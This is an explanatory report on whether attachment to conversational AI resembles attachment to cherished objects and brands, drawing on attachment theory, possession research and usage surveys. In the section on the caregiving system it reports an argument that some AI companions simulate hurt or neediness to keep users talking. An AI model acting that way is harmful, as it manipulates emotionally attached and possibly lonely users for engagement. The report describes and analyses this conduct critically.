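# When attachment to an AI system stops being like attachment to a cherished object

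## What is being compared

People form lasting bonds with objects and brands. They keep rings for fifty years, name their cars and buy the same brand of coffee for life, and psychologists and marketing researchers have studied such bonds for decades. Many people now also grow attached to conversational AI systems, which reply in fluent language to whatever a user types or says. Researchers disagree about whether this is the same kind of bond. The disagreement matters in practice because some researchers want rules for how chatbots may behave toward their users, and objects such as watches have never needed such rules.

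Suppose a woman wears her late grandmother's watch, has always driven the same make of car, and talks to a chatbot most nights before bed. She then loses all three in one year.

A *cherished object* is a particular thing its owner would not willingly swap for an identical one. If a burglar steals a watch that a woman's grandmother wore, another watch of the same model and year would be no use to her, because she wants the one her grandmother wore.

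Her attachment to her car is different. When a crash destroys it, she buys another of the same make with the insurance money and is content within a week. She was loyal to the make, so she would lose what she was attached to only if the manufacturer closed or began to build cars she disliked.

The chatbot is harder to classify. Its maker replaces the underlying model with a new one. Nothing has left her house, she still has her account and her old conversations, and she still gets an answer when she types. Yet she may feel that the one she used to talk to is gone. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that after two large updates, some users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companionship app, wrote that their chatbot had become "someone else". She cannot get a satisfactory replacement, as with the watch, although a great many strangers had the same product, as with the car. And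 a company decided to end it, which it had every right to do.

In this report, *the comparison* is the claim that attachment to an AI system is the same kind of bond as attachment to a cherished object. Testing it requires a few terms from psychology, whose meanings people tend to conflate when they talk about being "attached" to something.

### Attachment, care and make-believe company

In everyday speech, the woman is attached to the watch, the car and the chatbot. Attachment theory uses the word more narrowly. *AI in Psychotherapy* repeats John Bowlby's 1969 definition. Bowlby was explaining the tie between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended his theory to adult bonds. According to the theory, stress or discomfort triggers an innate system that drives a person to seek someone who seems reliable or protective.

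*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) names four markers of an *attachment relationship*. The person tries to stay close to the other (proximity maintenance), suffers when the other is gone (separation distress), turns to the other for comfort (safe haven), and draws enough confidence from the other to go off and explore (secure base). A toddler who wanders away from a parent in a playground and glances back is using the parent as a secure base. Of the four, a secure base is the hardest to imagine getting from a cherished object such as a watch. Whether users of AI systems show all four markers is disputed.

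Attachment theory also describes a *caregiving system*, the motivation to protect and comfort others who seem distressed or vulnerable. A frightened child goes to its mother because of the attachment system, and the mother picks the child up because of the caregiving system. A chatbot that acts hurt when its user says goodnight might engage the user's caregiving system, and De Freitas argues that some companies use such simulated need to keep people talking.

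A *parasocial relationship* is a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who does not know the person, such as a viewer's fondness for a newsreader. Writers on AI often borrow the term. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how relationships with AI products end, discusses "parasocial attachments to AI" in a passage that also draws on attachment theory. The term fits awkwardly because a chatbot, unlike a newsreader, answers every time, and its answer depends on what the user has just written. That does not settle whether there is anyone there to know the user.

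*Anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, is common and mostly harmless. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay written from inside an AI company, describes people who name their cars or feel bad for a robot vacuum stuck under the furniture. Its author once waved goodbye to a driverless taxi. People anthropomorphise cars as well as chatbots, so the habit alone does not show that attachment to an AI system differs from attachment to a cherished object.

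Attachment to an AI system is also not the same as believing that it thinks or feels. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that about half of the Replika users thought their chatbot had genuine humanlike qualities, while the others were ambivalent. A 52-year-old man who said he loved his chatbot was "not ready" to believe that it had thoughts and emotions.

### Companions and assistants

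An *AI companion* is a conversational AI product built for an ongoing emotional relationship. De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, says companions differ from general assistants in that they reply empathetically rather than neutrally, have no particular task to finish, and are designed to support a long-term bond. Examples include Replika, which has 2.5 million users by De Freitas's figures, and Character.AI, which has 28 million active users. ChatGPT is a general assistant. In research that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

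But people don't use AI products only as labeled. Someone who opens a general assistant to fix a spreadsheet may end up talking about a divorce. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) defines AI companionship as a bond resembling those people have with family, friends or romantic partners, and a general assistant can qualify under that definition. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption, which they say emerging policy shares, that the typical user is a lonely person who deliberately goes to a dedicated companion for comfort.

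### How common personal use is

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of internet-using adults in the United States had used a chatbot for a personal, social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. Most of these people used general-purpose chatbots; 83% had used ChatGPT, while 8% had used Character.AI.

The Center's 27% includes anyone who reported at least one of seven uses. These included romantic chat and companionship when lonely, but also amusing oneself, so someone who once asked ChatGPT for a limerick is counted. Boles overstates the figure by describing it as the share of "Americans" who use chatbots for matters like relationship advice and romantic chats.

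Among the 27%, 31% called their AI a friend and 53% said it was not one. When asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about one in fifteen internet-using adults, which is probably a better first guess at how many people have a bond worth explaining.

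Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower percentages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten US adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots*.

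Young people may be much more likely than older people to have an AI companion. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had one (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had such a friendship too.

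Plenty of users have no bond with their AI system. One respondent to the Center's survey said they would drop their current AI tool "for a better one with zero emotional response". People treat calculators the same way, and by the definition above, something treated that way is not a cherished object. The comparison concerns people like another respondent, who called ChatGPT "Bestie" and counted it among their friends.

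### When a difference counts

Chatbots differ from watches in a thousand ways, and most of the differences are irrelevant. A test is needed for the ones that matter.

Roughly, the usual account of attachment to a possession is that the owner uses the object and builds up a history with it. In time, it stands for people and periods of the owner's life, or even for part of who the owner is, as in the consumer researcher Russell Belk's idea of the extended self. A feature of AI systems breaks the comparison if it leaves an account that works for possessions unable to explain at least one of three things: how the bond forms, what is lost when it ends, or who can influence the person through it.

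Attachment to a chatbot may form differently from attachment to a cherished object. *Deco* (2026), a paper on turning people's cherished objects into AI agents, reviews research on adults who rely on things like plush toys for comfort. The toys give consistent comfort that the owner controls, but they are passive. Because they never react in unexpected ways, their emotional pull may fade as the owner gets used to them. Everything in such a bond comes from the owner. If a chatbot's replies change what the user tells it next, and telling it those things deepens the bond, then the chatbot also contributes to the bond.

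The watch is gone once the burglar takes it, but the woman may have lost her chatbot even though the app is still on her phone. To apply a theory of lost objects to her case, we would have to decide which object she lost, and there may not be a good answer.

The easiest difference to see is whether someone else can act on the person through the thing she is attached to. A thief can take her grandmother's watch from the woman, but the watchmaker cannot make it colder toward her. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls AI companions precarious attachment figures because their continuity depends on technical stability and corporate decisions. An update can change the personality, a feature can disappear without warning, or the platform can shut down. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and said the risk lies in users' exposure to what the company does.

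Neither the strength of a person's feelings nor whether the AI has feelings matters under this test. A widower may grieve more for a lost wedding ring than any user grieves for a chatbot, but strength alone doesn't make a bond a different kind. And a bond with an AI can form differently, end differently and leave a person vulnerable to a company's decisions even if the AI feels nothing.

A weakness of the test is that "an account that suffices for possessions" can be stretched, and a loose enough theory of possession would cover even a marriage. The account therefore has to rely only on what it already uses to explain attachment to watches and rings: ownership, a history of use, and what the object means to its owner.

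### De Freitas's seven features

De Freitas compares AI companions with four other targets of attachment on seven features that he proposes strengthen attachment and caregiving. In the original, he gives a full mark where a feature is strongly characteristic and a half mark where it is partial, inconsistent or weak. The version below uses one tick for both, so a tick means the feature is present at least to some degree.

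| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal (responds to what the person does) | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Empathetic (appears to understand the person's emotions) | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available (reliably there on demand) | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Sentient (people perceive an inner life in it) | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Validating (tends to affirm the person's feelings) | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
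| Non-judgmental (unlikely to criticise or reject) | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Elicits caregiving (behaves in ways that prompt protection or comfort) | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Only AI companions have a tick in every row, while objects have just one, for availability. On this scheme, a chatbot has much more in common with a dog than with a watch.

This is De Freitas's own classification in a working paper, not a measurement. He did not derive the ticks from users' ratings, and he describes them as ideal types that will not hold for every case. He also chose the rows because he theorizes that they intensify attachment, which partly explains why the AI column is full. There is no row for physical touch, or for lasting forty years, which a watch would do better than an AI system.

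Some cells are also debatable. Objects get no tick for being non-judgmental, even though they cannot judge anyone. De Freitas leaves a cell blank when a feature is absent or "not central", and presumably he means the latter here. AI companions get a tick for availability, but they are available only until the company closes the service. The table has no row for who controls the target. It is a good list of ways the bond might form differently, but it is of little use for understanding loss or outside control.

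### Four answers

Four answers to the question are in play.

- The bond is still attachment to a thing, and whatever person the user seems to meet is the user's own projection.
- The bond is engagement with a fiction, in which the user plays along with a character much as a reader or a gamer does.
- The bond is a true attachment relationship, with all four markers present.
- The evidence does not yet show attachment, whatever users and headlines call it.

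The first draws support from the philosopher Jonathan Birch's position that the characters in conversations with AI are anthropomorphic projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out this position. Wilson is the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. But Birch's position is about what the character is, so someone could accept all of it and still find that the bond forms in a way that a bond with a volleyball could not.

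Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, defend the fiction view, describing an elaborate make-believe in which the user gives the AI a life of its own, including things it does while the user is away. Tom Roberts developed the idea further in "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026). According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he thinks it explains why people can be fond of a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. That may be right for most users, but it fits less well with the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* who felt a moral responsibility toward their chatbot, some of them without thinking its humanlike abilities were real. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the fiction view offers insight but denies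 that it settles the ethical worries.

De Freitas is the clearest advocate of true attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes an opposing review, in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but conclude that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

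These answers are more compatible than they seem. Projection and fiction concern what the user is dealing with, while the dispute over attachment concerns how the user behaves, so a person could be truly attached to a character they know is fictional. Even if the reviewers are right, the comparison could still fail, because a company can change the woman's chatbot overnight whether or not she shows all four markers.

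## How people become attached to possessions

When the grandmother bought her watch, it lay in a jeweller's tray beside others of the same model, and she would have been happy with any of them. Fifty years later, her granddaughter would not accept another in exchange. The watch has probably got worse since then, so it must be irreplaceable because of what people have done with it and what they believe about it.

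### How an object stops being stock

The change begins with use. *Possessions and the Extended Self* (Belk, 1988) draws on the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre to explain how a thing comes to feel like part of a person. She can control it, either by taking it for her own use or by mastering something she could never own, as a climber does with a mountain. She can also make the thing, or get to know it thoroughly. Belk adds a sort of contamination, in which things that stay near a person long enough come to feel like part of her out of habit. The grandmother didn't make her watch, but she wound it every morning, knew that it ran four minutes slow and wore it against her skin.

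Belk drew this account from other people's ideas and ran no experiments, but experimenters have since tested parts of it. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) describes a study in which children preferred a toy they had made to an identical one they had not made. Handling a toy or drawing a picture of it had no such effect. This supports the idea that making a thing ties it to its maker. It also suggests that attachment through habit takes longer to form than a laboratory session allows.

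Possessions acquire a history as people use them. When Linda Price and her colleagues interviewed 80 older people about their special possessions, a 70-year-old called Diane said that the things in her house were "almost like a history of our life". In *The psychology of stuff and things*, Jarrett (2013) takes this as typical of how cherished objects come to stand for particular memories.

Owners tend to stop treating an object with such a history as a commodity. Belk credits the anthropologist Igor Kopytoff with the test for this, which is whether the owner would sell it. The change can be reversed, as when parents keep their children's outgrown clothes and toys in the attic until the "hot memories" have cooled and then get rid of them, which they often do.

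Some objects even become part of how the owner sees herself, a change consumer researchers describe as "mine" turning into "me". This can happen in different ways. The granddaughter neither bought nor made the watch, but Belk allows that a gift can become part of the self through the relationship between giver and receiver.

The most careful definition of possession attachment comes from an integrative review that Susan Kleine and Stacey Baker published in 2004. It concerns one specific material object that a person has "psychologically appropriated, decommodified, and singularized", in the words that Ferraro, Escalas and Bettman (2010), in *Our possessions, our selves*, quote. To decommodify a thing is to stop treating it as something with a price, and to singularize it is to treat it as one of a kind. Kleine and Baker list nine characteristics:

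- The attachment is to a specific object, not to a product category or a brand.
- The owner has psychologically appropriated the object.
- The object extends the owner's self.
- The owner has decommodified and singularized it.
- The person and the object have a personal history.
- The attachment can be strong or weak.
- It has many facets, so one watch can stand for a grandmother, a childhood and a house.
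- It is emotionally complex, and may hurt as well as please.
- It changes as the owner's sense of self changes.

The watch fits all of these. The car does not, because Kleine and Baker set loyalty to a brand aside as a separate matter.

### Why an exact duplicate will not do

The psychologist Bruce Hood says in Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets* that most people would refuse to swap their wedding ring for an indistinguishable replica. Hood and Paul Bloom found a way to offer small children the same kind of swap.

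Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, showed children aged three to six a machine that appeared to copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in the replicas. Children with an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy they slept with, brought it from home, and the others brought a toy they liked. After demonstrating the machine with a laboratory toy, the experimenters asked each child to choose between the object from home and its duplicate.

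When offered a copy of their toy from a copying machine, children with an ordinary toy tended to choose the copy, according to Gelman and Echelbarger, presumably because the machine made it exciting. Children with an attachment object mostly wanted the original. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter of them refused to let anyone copy it, and that most of those who agreed wanted their own toy back. Jarrett puts the number of refusals at four, so the group was small. (Gelman and Echelbarger write that most of the children refused the machine, which doesn't fit either figure.) A few obedient children agreed to a copy and then burst into tears. The same children had happily accepted a copy of the experimenter's toy, so they weren't afraid of the machine itself.

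In a second study, Hood and Bloom showed six-year-olds a metal goblet and its copy. Children who were told the goblet was special because it was made of precious metal thought the copy was worth just as much, while those told it had once belonged to the Queen thought the copy was worth less.

This raises the old philosophical question of what the duplicate could lack if we assume it matches the original in everything anyone could see, feel or weigh.

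Hood and Bloom argue that people imagine an invisible essence in the object, which the machine cannot copy. Gelman and Echelbarger give the less mysterious answer that the duplicate lacks the original's history. Even if a copy of the watch had every scratch in the right place, the woman's grandmother would not have worn it. On this view, the woman makes no mistake when she refuses the copy, because she values a fact about the past that copying the metal cannot reproduce.

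Children seem to keep track of an object's history. Researchers showed four- and five-year-olds two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls, one of which had been in the room while the child drew a picture. The children said the other doll did not know what they had drawn. In another study, three-year-olds preferred their own scuffed and discoloured toy to a new one of the same type, but they understood that its history mattered only to them and expected the researcher to prefer the new one.

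History can't be the whole explanation, though. Washing an object doesn't change its past, yet people valued a celebrity's belongings less when experimenters told them the items had been sterilised. Children were also more willing to lend their favourite object to a morally bad character once the object had been thoroughly cleaned. These people were apparently thinking of something like a physical trace, which washing can remove. Ownership is another possible explanation, because preschoolers treat owned objects as non-interchangeable even when nobody is attached to them. In *Identical but not interchangeable* (McEwan, Pesowski and Friedman, 2016), children said that the victim of a theft could take back her own property but not an identical object belonging to the thief. But the other children in Hood and Bloom's study also owned their toys and readily gave them up for copies, so ownership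 alone does not produce the refusal.

*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, by Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, describes an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds watched a machine apparently duplicate a hamster. The children thought that the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. A child could therefore prefer the original hamster because the copy might lack its memories, but children also want their original blanket, which has no memories to lose.

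### Grief for things

Ferraro and colleagues review studies in which burglary victims mourned their stolen possessions and felt that they had lost a piece of their lives. In one study from 1980, victims said that the psychological loss was greater than the financial one, and felt that the burglary had changed the type of person they were. Some of that distress must come from having a stranger in their home, but people can describe similar distress after a house fire, which involves no intruder. One woman whose house burned down called it "a form of death".

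Ferraro and colleagues studied which losses hurt most. In their first study, 137 adults recalled permanently losing a cherished possession. These possessions included a diamond ring and a watch, but also a towel and an umbrella. Participants rated how much they had missed and pined for the possession, and how far they agreed with statements such as "This possession was part of who I am". In the second study, 361 adults imagined losing a treasured gift that someone else had given them or that they had given themselves.

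In both studies, people reported more distress at losing a possession that had a stronger link to the self, even after the researchers allowed for how important the thing was and how happy it made its owner. When the link was one standard deviation stronger, separation distress was higher by 0.30 standard deviations for remembered losses and 0.46 for imagined ones. Price had no detectable effect on the link, although people rated expensive things as somewhat more important.

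The link between owner and object was strongest when the object represented a part of life on which the owner based her self-esteem. For example, someone who prizes achievement may be upset to lose a sports trophy but indifferent to losing a family photograph.

These are correlations, as Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge, and a person who is still sad about a lost ring may exaggerate how much it reflected who she was. The first study also asked people to recall something that had "helped to define who you are (were)", which steered them toward the kind of loss that the theory is about. The second study did not use that wording and found the same pattern, though for hypothetical losses.

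### Comfort from things

A two-year-old who screams for her blanket wants comfort. In 1953 the English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called such a thing a *transitional object*. It is one of the first things a baby treats as "not me". It stands in for the mother when she is away, and it helps the child manage without her because the child can clutch it, drop it and get it back at will. Winnicott thought the comfort came partly from the cloth and partly from the child's imagination, and that sensible parents do not ask the child which it is.

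Gelman and Echelbarger cite estimates that about 60% of middle-class children in the United States have an attachment object, such as a blanket. Jarrett reports that fewer children have one in Tokyo than in New York, and that children in Tokyo more often share a bed or room with their parents. We would expect this pattern if the object substitutes for a parent, although the two cities differ in many other ways.

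Adults may also use objects as stand-ins for people. In a 2012 article, Keefer, Mark Landau and colleagues reported that participants felt more attached to objects after being reminded that people close to them were unreliable. A second study traced the effect to attachment anxiety, the worry that close others will not be there when needed.

The evidence from children does not support the general claim that people who cling to things have been let down by people. In *Attachment to Soft Objects*, Van IJzendoorn, Goossens and colleagues studied 66 Dutch children and found no difference in attachment to blankets and cuddly toys between those who were securely attached to their mothers and those who were anxiously attached. This is compatible with Keefer's finding that objects can make up for unreliable people, because Keefer looked at the effect of a passing reminder of that unreliability, while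 the Dutch researchers looked at a settled relationship.

### Company without a reply

An 86-year-old woman in residential care in New Zealand had a ceramic plate that reminded her of her mother. She told researchers that she loved having it "to keep me company". Nothing suggests that her attachment depended on the plate responding to her.

Children also credit some of their things with minds. *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached*, by Gjersoe, Hall and Hood, found that they do this selectively, with toys they are attached to. The attachment could be either a cause or a result of imagining that a toy has a mind. Some of this may be pretence. A child who brings home several rocks so that none will be lonely might, if pressed, admit that rocks don't get lonely, and the children who denied that the second Pooh knew about their drawing may only have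 been playing along.

Experimental evidence suggests that thinking of an object as a person can strengthen an adult's attachment to it. Jesse Chandler and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2010 that people led to think about their cars in human terms became less willing to replace them, and gave less weight to how well the cars worked when deciding whether to do so.

Hoarding shows how strong attachment to objects can become. Jarrett describes a man who had 60 tonnes of rubbish in his garden and could reach his kitchen only by crawling through a tunnel of junk. Collectors are also reluctant to throw things away, so reluctance alone is not enough for a diagnosis. A British study compared 29 people who met the proposed criteria for hoarding disorder with 20 collectors, and found that the hoarders were more impulsive and less selective, and had problems at work and in their relationships as a result.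 Other research has found that people who hoard want to keep control over their possessions and feel an exaggerated responsibility for them. This sense of responsibility looks rather like the protectiveness people feel toward someone who depends on them, even though the possessions have not asked for protection.

A user who says that a chatbot keeps her company, or that she would feel guilty about deleting it, is describing feelings that people also have about plates and cars.

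### Disputes over the extended self

*Belk's (1988) "Possessions and the extended self" Revisited*, a history of the idea, counts Belk's article as the most cited in the history of the *Journal of Consumer Research*. Within a year of publishing it, the journal published an attack by Cohen, who complained that the concept could not be falsified and predicted nothing. He also asked where attachment ends and the self begins. For example, are a car and good suits part of a man who uses them to look successful but knows they are props? If a woman says she lost part of herself when her dog died, Cohen would treat that as a figure of speech, since her mind and memories are intact.

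Belk replied that the boundary of the self is a matter of perception and varies between people and cultures. Parents, for example, feel an attack on their child as an attack on themselves, wherever a theory places that boundary. He later conceded more than Cohen had asked. Thompson (2024), in *Towards an ontology of consumers as distributed networks*, traces how Belk came to deny that there is any single core self and to call our sense of one an illusion. Without a core self, the question of where it ends no longer arises, but there is also little for possessions to extend. Belk has since answered that his subject was always the "me" that a person sees when she considers herself, not the "I" that does the thinking.

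Ferraro and colleagues better answer the charge that the concept predicts nothing. They measured a possession's link to the self separately from its importance and people's affection for it, and found that the link predicted distress over loss that the other two did not fully explain. Their scale still records only what people say about themselves, so Cohen could still call the concept a figure of speech.

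Culture is a more serious limit. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a duplicating machine and to value an original object and its copy. For a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, Americans rated the original 79 out of 100 on average and the copy 29. Indians rated them 60 and 49, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. The two groups hardly differed on a moon rock or a dinosaur bone. A follow-up with 609 people replaced Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian participants did value the original more, but by a smaller margin than the Americans. None of the objects belonged to the participants, so the study doesn't show that Indians are less attached to their own possessions. But it is a reason to be cautious about a theory of the self that Western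 researchers based mostly on Western owners.

Belk's concept of the extended self is too broad for this comparison. It includes other people, places and even body organs as well as possessions, so it could also describe a marriage. Kleine and Baker's account is the better one to test because it is narrower.

### What the account takes for granted

On that narrower account, a history of use is a history of what the owner did. She wound the watch, wore it and had it with her at the hospital. The watch contributed by staying the same. Belk has lately questioned whether objects are so passive, citing the anthropologist Alfred Gell's example of a car that breaks down at night and leaves the driver suddenly at the mercy of something she normally controls. Possessions can also overwhelm an older person who has put off downsizing for too long. These are fair points, but nothing the driver said to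 the car would have affected whether it broke down.

An object's meaning also comes from people. The anthropologist Grant McCracken described a woman he called Lois Roget, who hoped to leave her children some antique furniture and the stories of the ancestors who had owned it. Her children wanted neither the furniture nor the stories. The chairs were still sound, but without someone who cared about the stories, they were just old chairs. Belk points out that some meanings outlast the owner, as with a music box that belonged to Winston Churchill, though this still depends on somebody knowing that it was his.

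The owner also controls the object. She can mend the watch, lend it or leave it in a drawer for ten years. This account also applies to possessions that aren't physical. A thesis that Jarrett cites found that younger people readily saw their digital possessions as extensions of themselves. In *Extended Self in a Digital World* (2013), Belk argued that such things feel like part of us because we feel that we control them. He also noted that our control online is incomplete, because other people help shape the self we present when they tag us in photographs and add comments.

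Winnicott's rule for the transitional object was that it must never change unless the child changes it. Parents discover this when they wash a child's blanket and it no longer smells right. They can usually repair the damage by giving the blanket back and waiting for the smell to return. The company that made the blanket is not involved.

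## How people relate to brands and the companies behind them

When a coffee company changes its roast, people who loved the old one may find out by tasting the new one. The company that makes the woman's favorite make of car could likewise change its cars without telling her, but such a decision wouldn't alter the watch she is attached to.

A *brand relationship* is a consumer's lasting bond with a brand, described in terms borrowed from human relationships. Researchers have argued for nearly thirty years about whether those terms fit.

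### Three women and their brands

In *Consumers and Their Brands*, the marketing researcher Susan Fournier (1998) argued that people form relationships with brands. She interviewed three women for 12 to 15 hours each, in four or five sessions over three months. AcaWiki's summary of the paper describes all three. Jean, 59, tended a small bar, took pride in her housekeeping and was committed to more than 40 brands of food and cleaning products. Karen, a recently divorced mother of 39, usually bought whatever was cheapest, but was loyal to Reebok and a few other brands and avoided Dial because her ex-husband had chosen it. Vicki, a 23-year-old student, switched brands as she tried out different identities.

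Fournier identified fifteen types of relationship from these interviews, and Todd lists them all in *Developing Brand Relationship Theory for Festivals*. Four are friendships: best, casual, childhood and compartmentalized. Seven more are kinships, committed partnerships, arranged marriages, marriages of convenience, secret affairs, courtships and flings. The unhappy ones are dependencies, enmities, enslavements and rebounds. Fournier also proposed six facets of a relationship's quality: love and passion, connection to the self, interdependence, commitment, intimacy and partner quality, which is roughly how well the brand meets its obligations to the customer. Connection to the self is close to Belk's extended self. Partner quality has no real counterpart in the research on possessions, since an object such as a ring has no obligations to its owner.

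A sample of three women is too small to show how common such bonds are, and the fifteen labels are Fournier's own. She also uses the word "relationship" very broadly. In the *Handbook of Brand Relationships* (2009), she recalls that Karen bought Tide, All or Cheer because one of the three was sure to be on sale, and she counts this as a less emotional kind of brand relationship. But a shopper who will take any of three detergents is hardly attached to one of them. In the same chapter, Fournier warns against implying that all consumers form relationships to the same degree.

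### A company's decisions as conduct

Fournier starts from the premise that both parties to a relationship must affect it. The customer obviously does, so the difficulty is showing that the brand does too.

People readily treat brands as if they had personalities, and companies encourage this with characters like the Pillsbury Doughboy. A brand can also remind someone of a person, as in Fournier's example of the air freshener that a grandmother kept in her bathroom. The air freshener is a little like the grandmother's watch, except that any can of the same brand can remind someone of her.

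Fournier does not think this is enough, because a partner has to do something. She therefore counts the company's everyday marketing decisions as the brand's behaviour. Psychologists who study first impressions have found that people infer traits from behaviour, such as generosity in someone who always pays for lunch. Fournier argues that customers do the same with companies. They may decide that a brand is stingy if the firm quietly shrinks its chocolate bar, or decent if it replaces a broken kettle without a fuss. Customers combine these impressions into a character and respond to it the next time something happens.

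In the 2009 chapter she goes further and calls the question of how human a brand seems a "red herring", since every company makes marketing decisions whether or not it has a mascot.

### What attachment scales predict

Thomson, MacInnis and Park (2005), in *The Ties That Bind*, built a questionnaire to measure how attached people are to brands. They started with 39 adjectives, added ten that students suggested, and cut the list to ten: affectionate, loved, friendly, peaceful, passionate, delighted, captivated, connected, bonded and attached. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rate how well each word describes their feelings about a brand.

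To check the scale, the researchers asked 184 students about a brand they were either strongly or weakly attached to. The students also answered questions, adapted from studies of bonds between people, about the four markers of an attachment relationship. Those who scored high on the ten adjectives also tended to score high on all four markers, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.80.

There are two reasons to doubt that people can have a true attachment relationship with a brand of shampoo, even though the results nominally support it. First, even students thinking of a strong attachment gave average ratings of only 3.63 for safe haven and 3.84 for secure base, both below the midpoint of 4. Second, the four markers correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.90, so the students may have reported the same general fondness four times. The same doubt applies to any study that gives users of AI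 systems a similar questionnaire.

The scale is better at predicting what people say they will pay. In another study, Thomson and colleagues surveyed 179 people at a science museum and outside a restaurant. People who were more attached to a brand were more loyal to it, even after the researchers accounted for how much they liked it, how satisfied they were with it and how much it mattered to them. Of these measures, only attachment significantly predicted how far above the average price people said they would go, though they did not have to pay it.

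When the researchers asked for strong attachments, the average score was only about 4.0 to 4.5 out of 7. They suggest that extremely strong attachments to brands may be rare, or that managers have plenty of room to strengthen people's existing attachments.

C. Whan Park, one of the three, later worked with other colleagues on a measure that relies less on emotion words. It combines how far a brand feels like part of the self with how readily thoughts and feelings about it come to mind, which they call prominence. According to *A 'brand' new world* (2010), a news release from the University of Southern California, this measure predicted people's actual behaviour significantly better than the strength of their attitude to the brand did. That makes sense, since people can think highly of a brand without ever buying it.

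### An erased photo album

These studies measured bonds people already had, but Aaker, Fournier and Brasel (2004), in *When Good Brands Do Bad*, tried to create new ones and then damage them. In 2000 they invented an online photography company called Captura and asked people to test it before its supposed launch. Forty-eight people completed the study, dealing with Captura twelve times over two months. Captura sent them a free disposable camera, developed their pictures and put them in an online album.

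Half the participants saw a "sincere" version of Captura, with soft browns, a sitting St Bernard and emails that began "Hello". The other half saw an "exciting" version, with bright colours, a jumping Dalmatian puppy and emails that began "Hey!". On day 45, a random half of each group received an email saying their album had been lost through an employee's mistake. Three days later, Captura apologised and restored the album.

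The researchers measured commitment, intimacy, satisfaction and self-connection at three points. The averages for self-connection, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the pattern:

| Captura's personality | Album | Day 22 | Day 47, after the loss | Day 54, after the apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Never lost | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Sincere | Lost and restored | 3.28 | 1.83 | 1.95 |
| Exciting | Never lost | 3.52 | 2.36 | 2.15 |
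| Exciting | Lost and restored | 3.68 | 3.24 | 3.93 |

When nothing went wrong, people grew closer to the sincere brand and lost interest in the exciting one. Losing the album badly damaged people's bond with the sincere brand, and the apology did not repair it. Customers of the exciting brand who lost their album and got it back ended up feeling closer to the brand than those who never lost theirs.

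Aaker and colleagues trace this to partner quality. Customers of the sincere Captura had come to see it as dependable, and the loss of their photos contradicted that. Those who used the exciting version hadn't formed that opinion, so the recovery of their photos may have given them their first reason to trust it. When the researchers controlled for partner quality, most of the combined effect of personality and mistake disappeared.

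The main analysis covers only the 40 people who completed all three questionnaires, ten in each row of the table. Aaker and colleagues admit that, with scores this low, some readers may doubt that any relationships formed. The exciting brand's revival is also hard to interpret, because the customers who lost an album also got an apology and their album back. Some of them said before they got it back that they wanted a stronger relationship with Captura, so the apology and recovery cannot be the whole explanation.

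Still, both versions of Captura offered the same service and lost the same albums. They differed only in manner, and that difference changed how damaging the mistake was. A company that adopts a warm tone raises expectations that it may later disappoint.

### Can a brand give anything back?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that anyone has a relationship with a brand. Captura's customers may have felt let down by a brand that had no feelings about them. The sceptic would say that "relationship" is a metaphor that brings in ideas such as mutual commitment, which apply to a marriage but not to a detergent. Anders Bengtsson's *Toward a critique of brand relationships* (2009), which first appeared in 2003, is the best-known case against borrowing so freely from human relationships.

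Fournier had already conceded much of this in her 1998 article, where she wrote that the brand is "simply a collection of perceptions held in the mind of the consumer" and that it cannot act, think or feel except through the manager who runs it. Her reply is that the manager's decisions are enough, because they are real and affect the customer. Her weaker argument is that a partner need not be an ordinary human being, since people have relationships with film stars, God and pets. But a dog responds to its owner, and believers generally think that God responds to them. A fan's bond with a film star is parasocial, which is roughly how a sceptic would describe a customer's bond with a brand.

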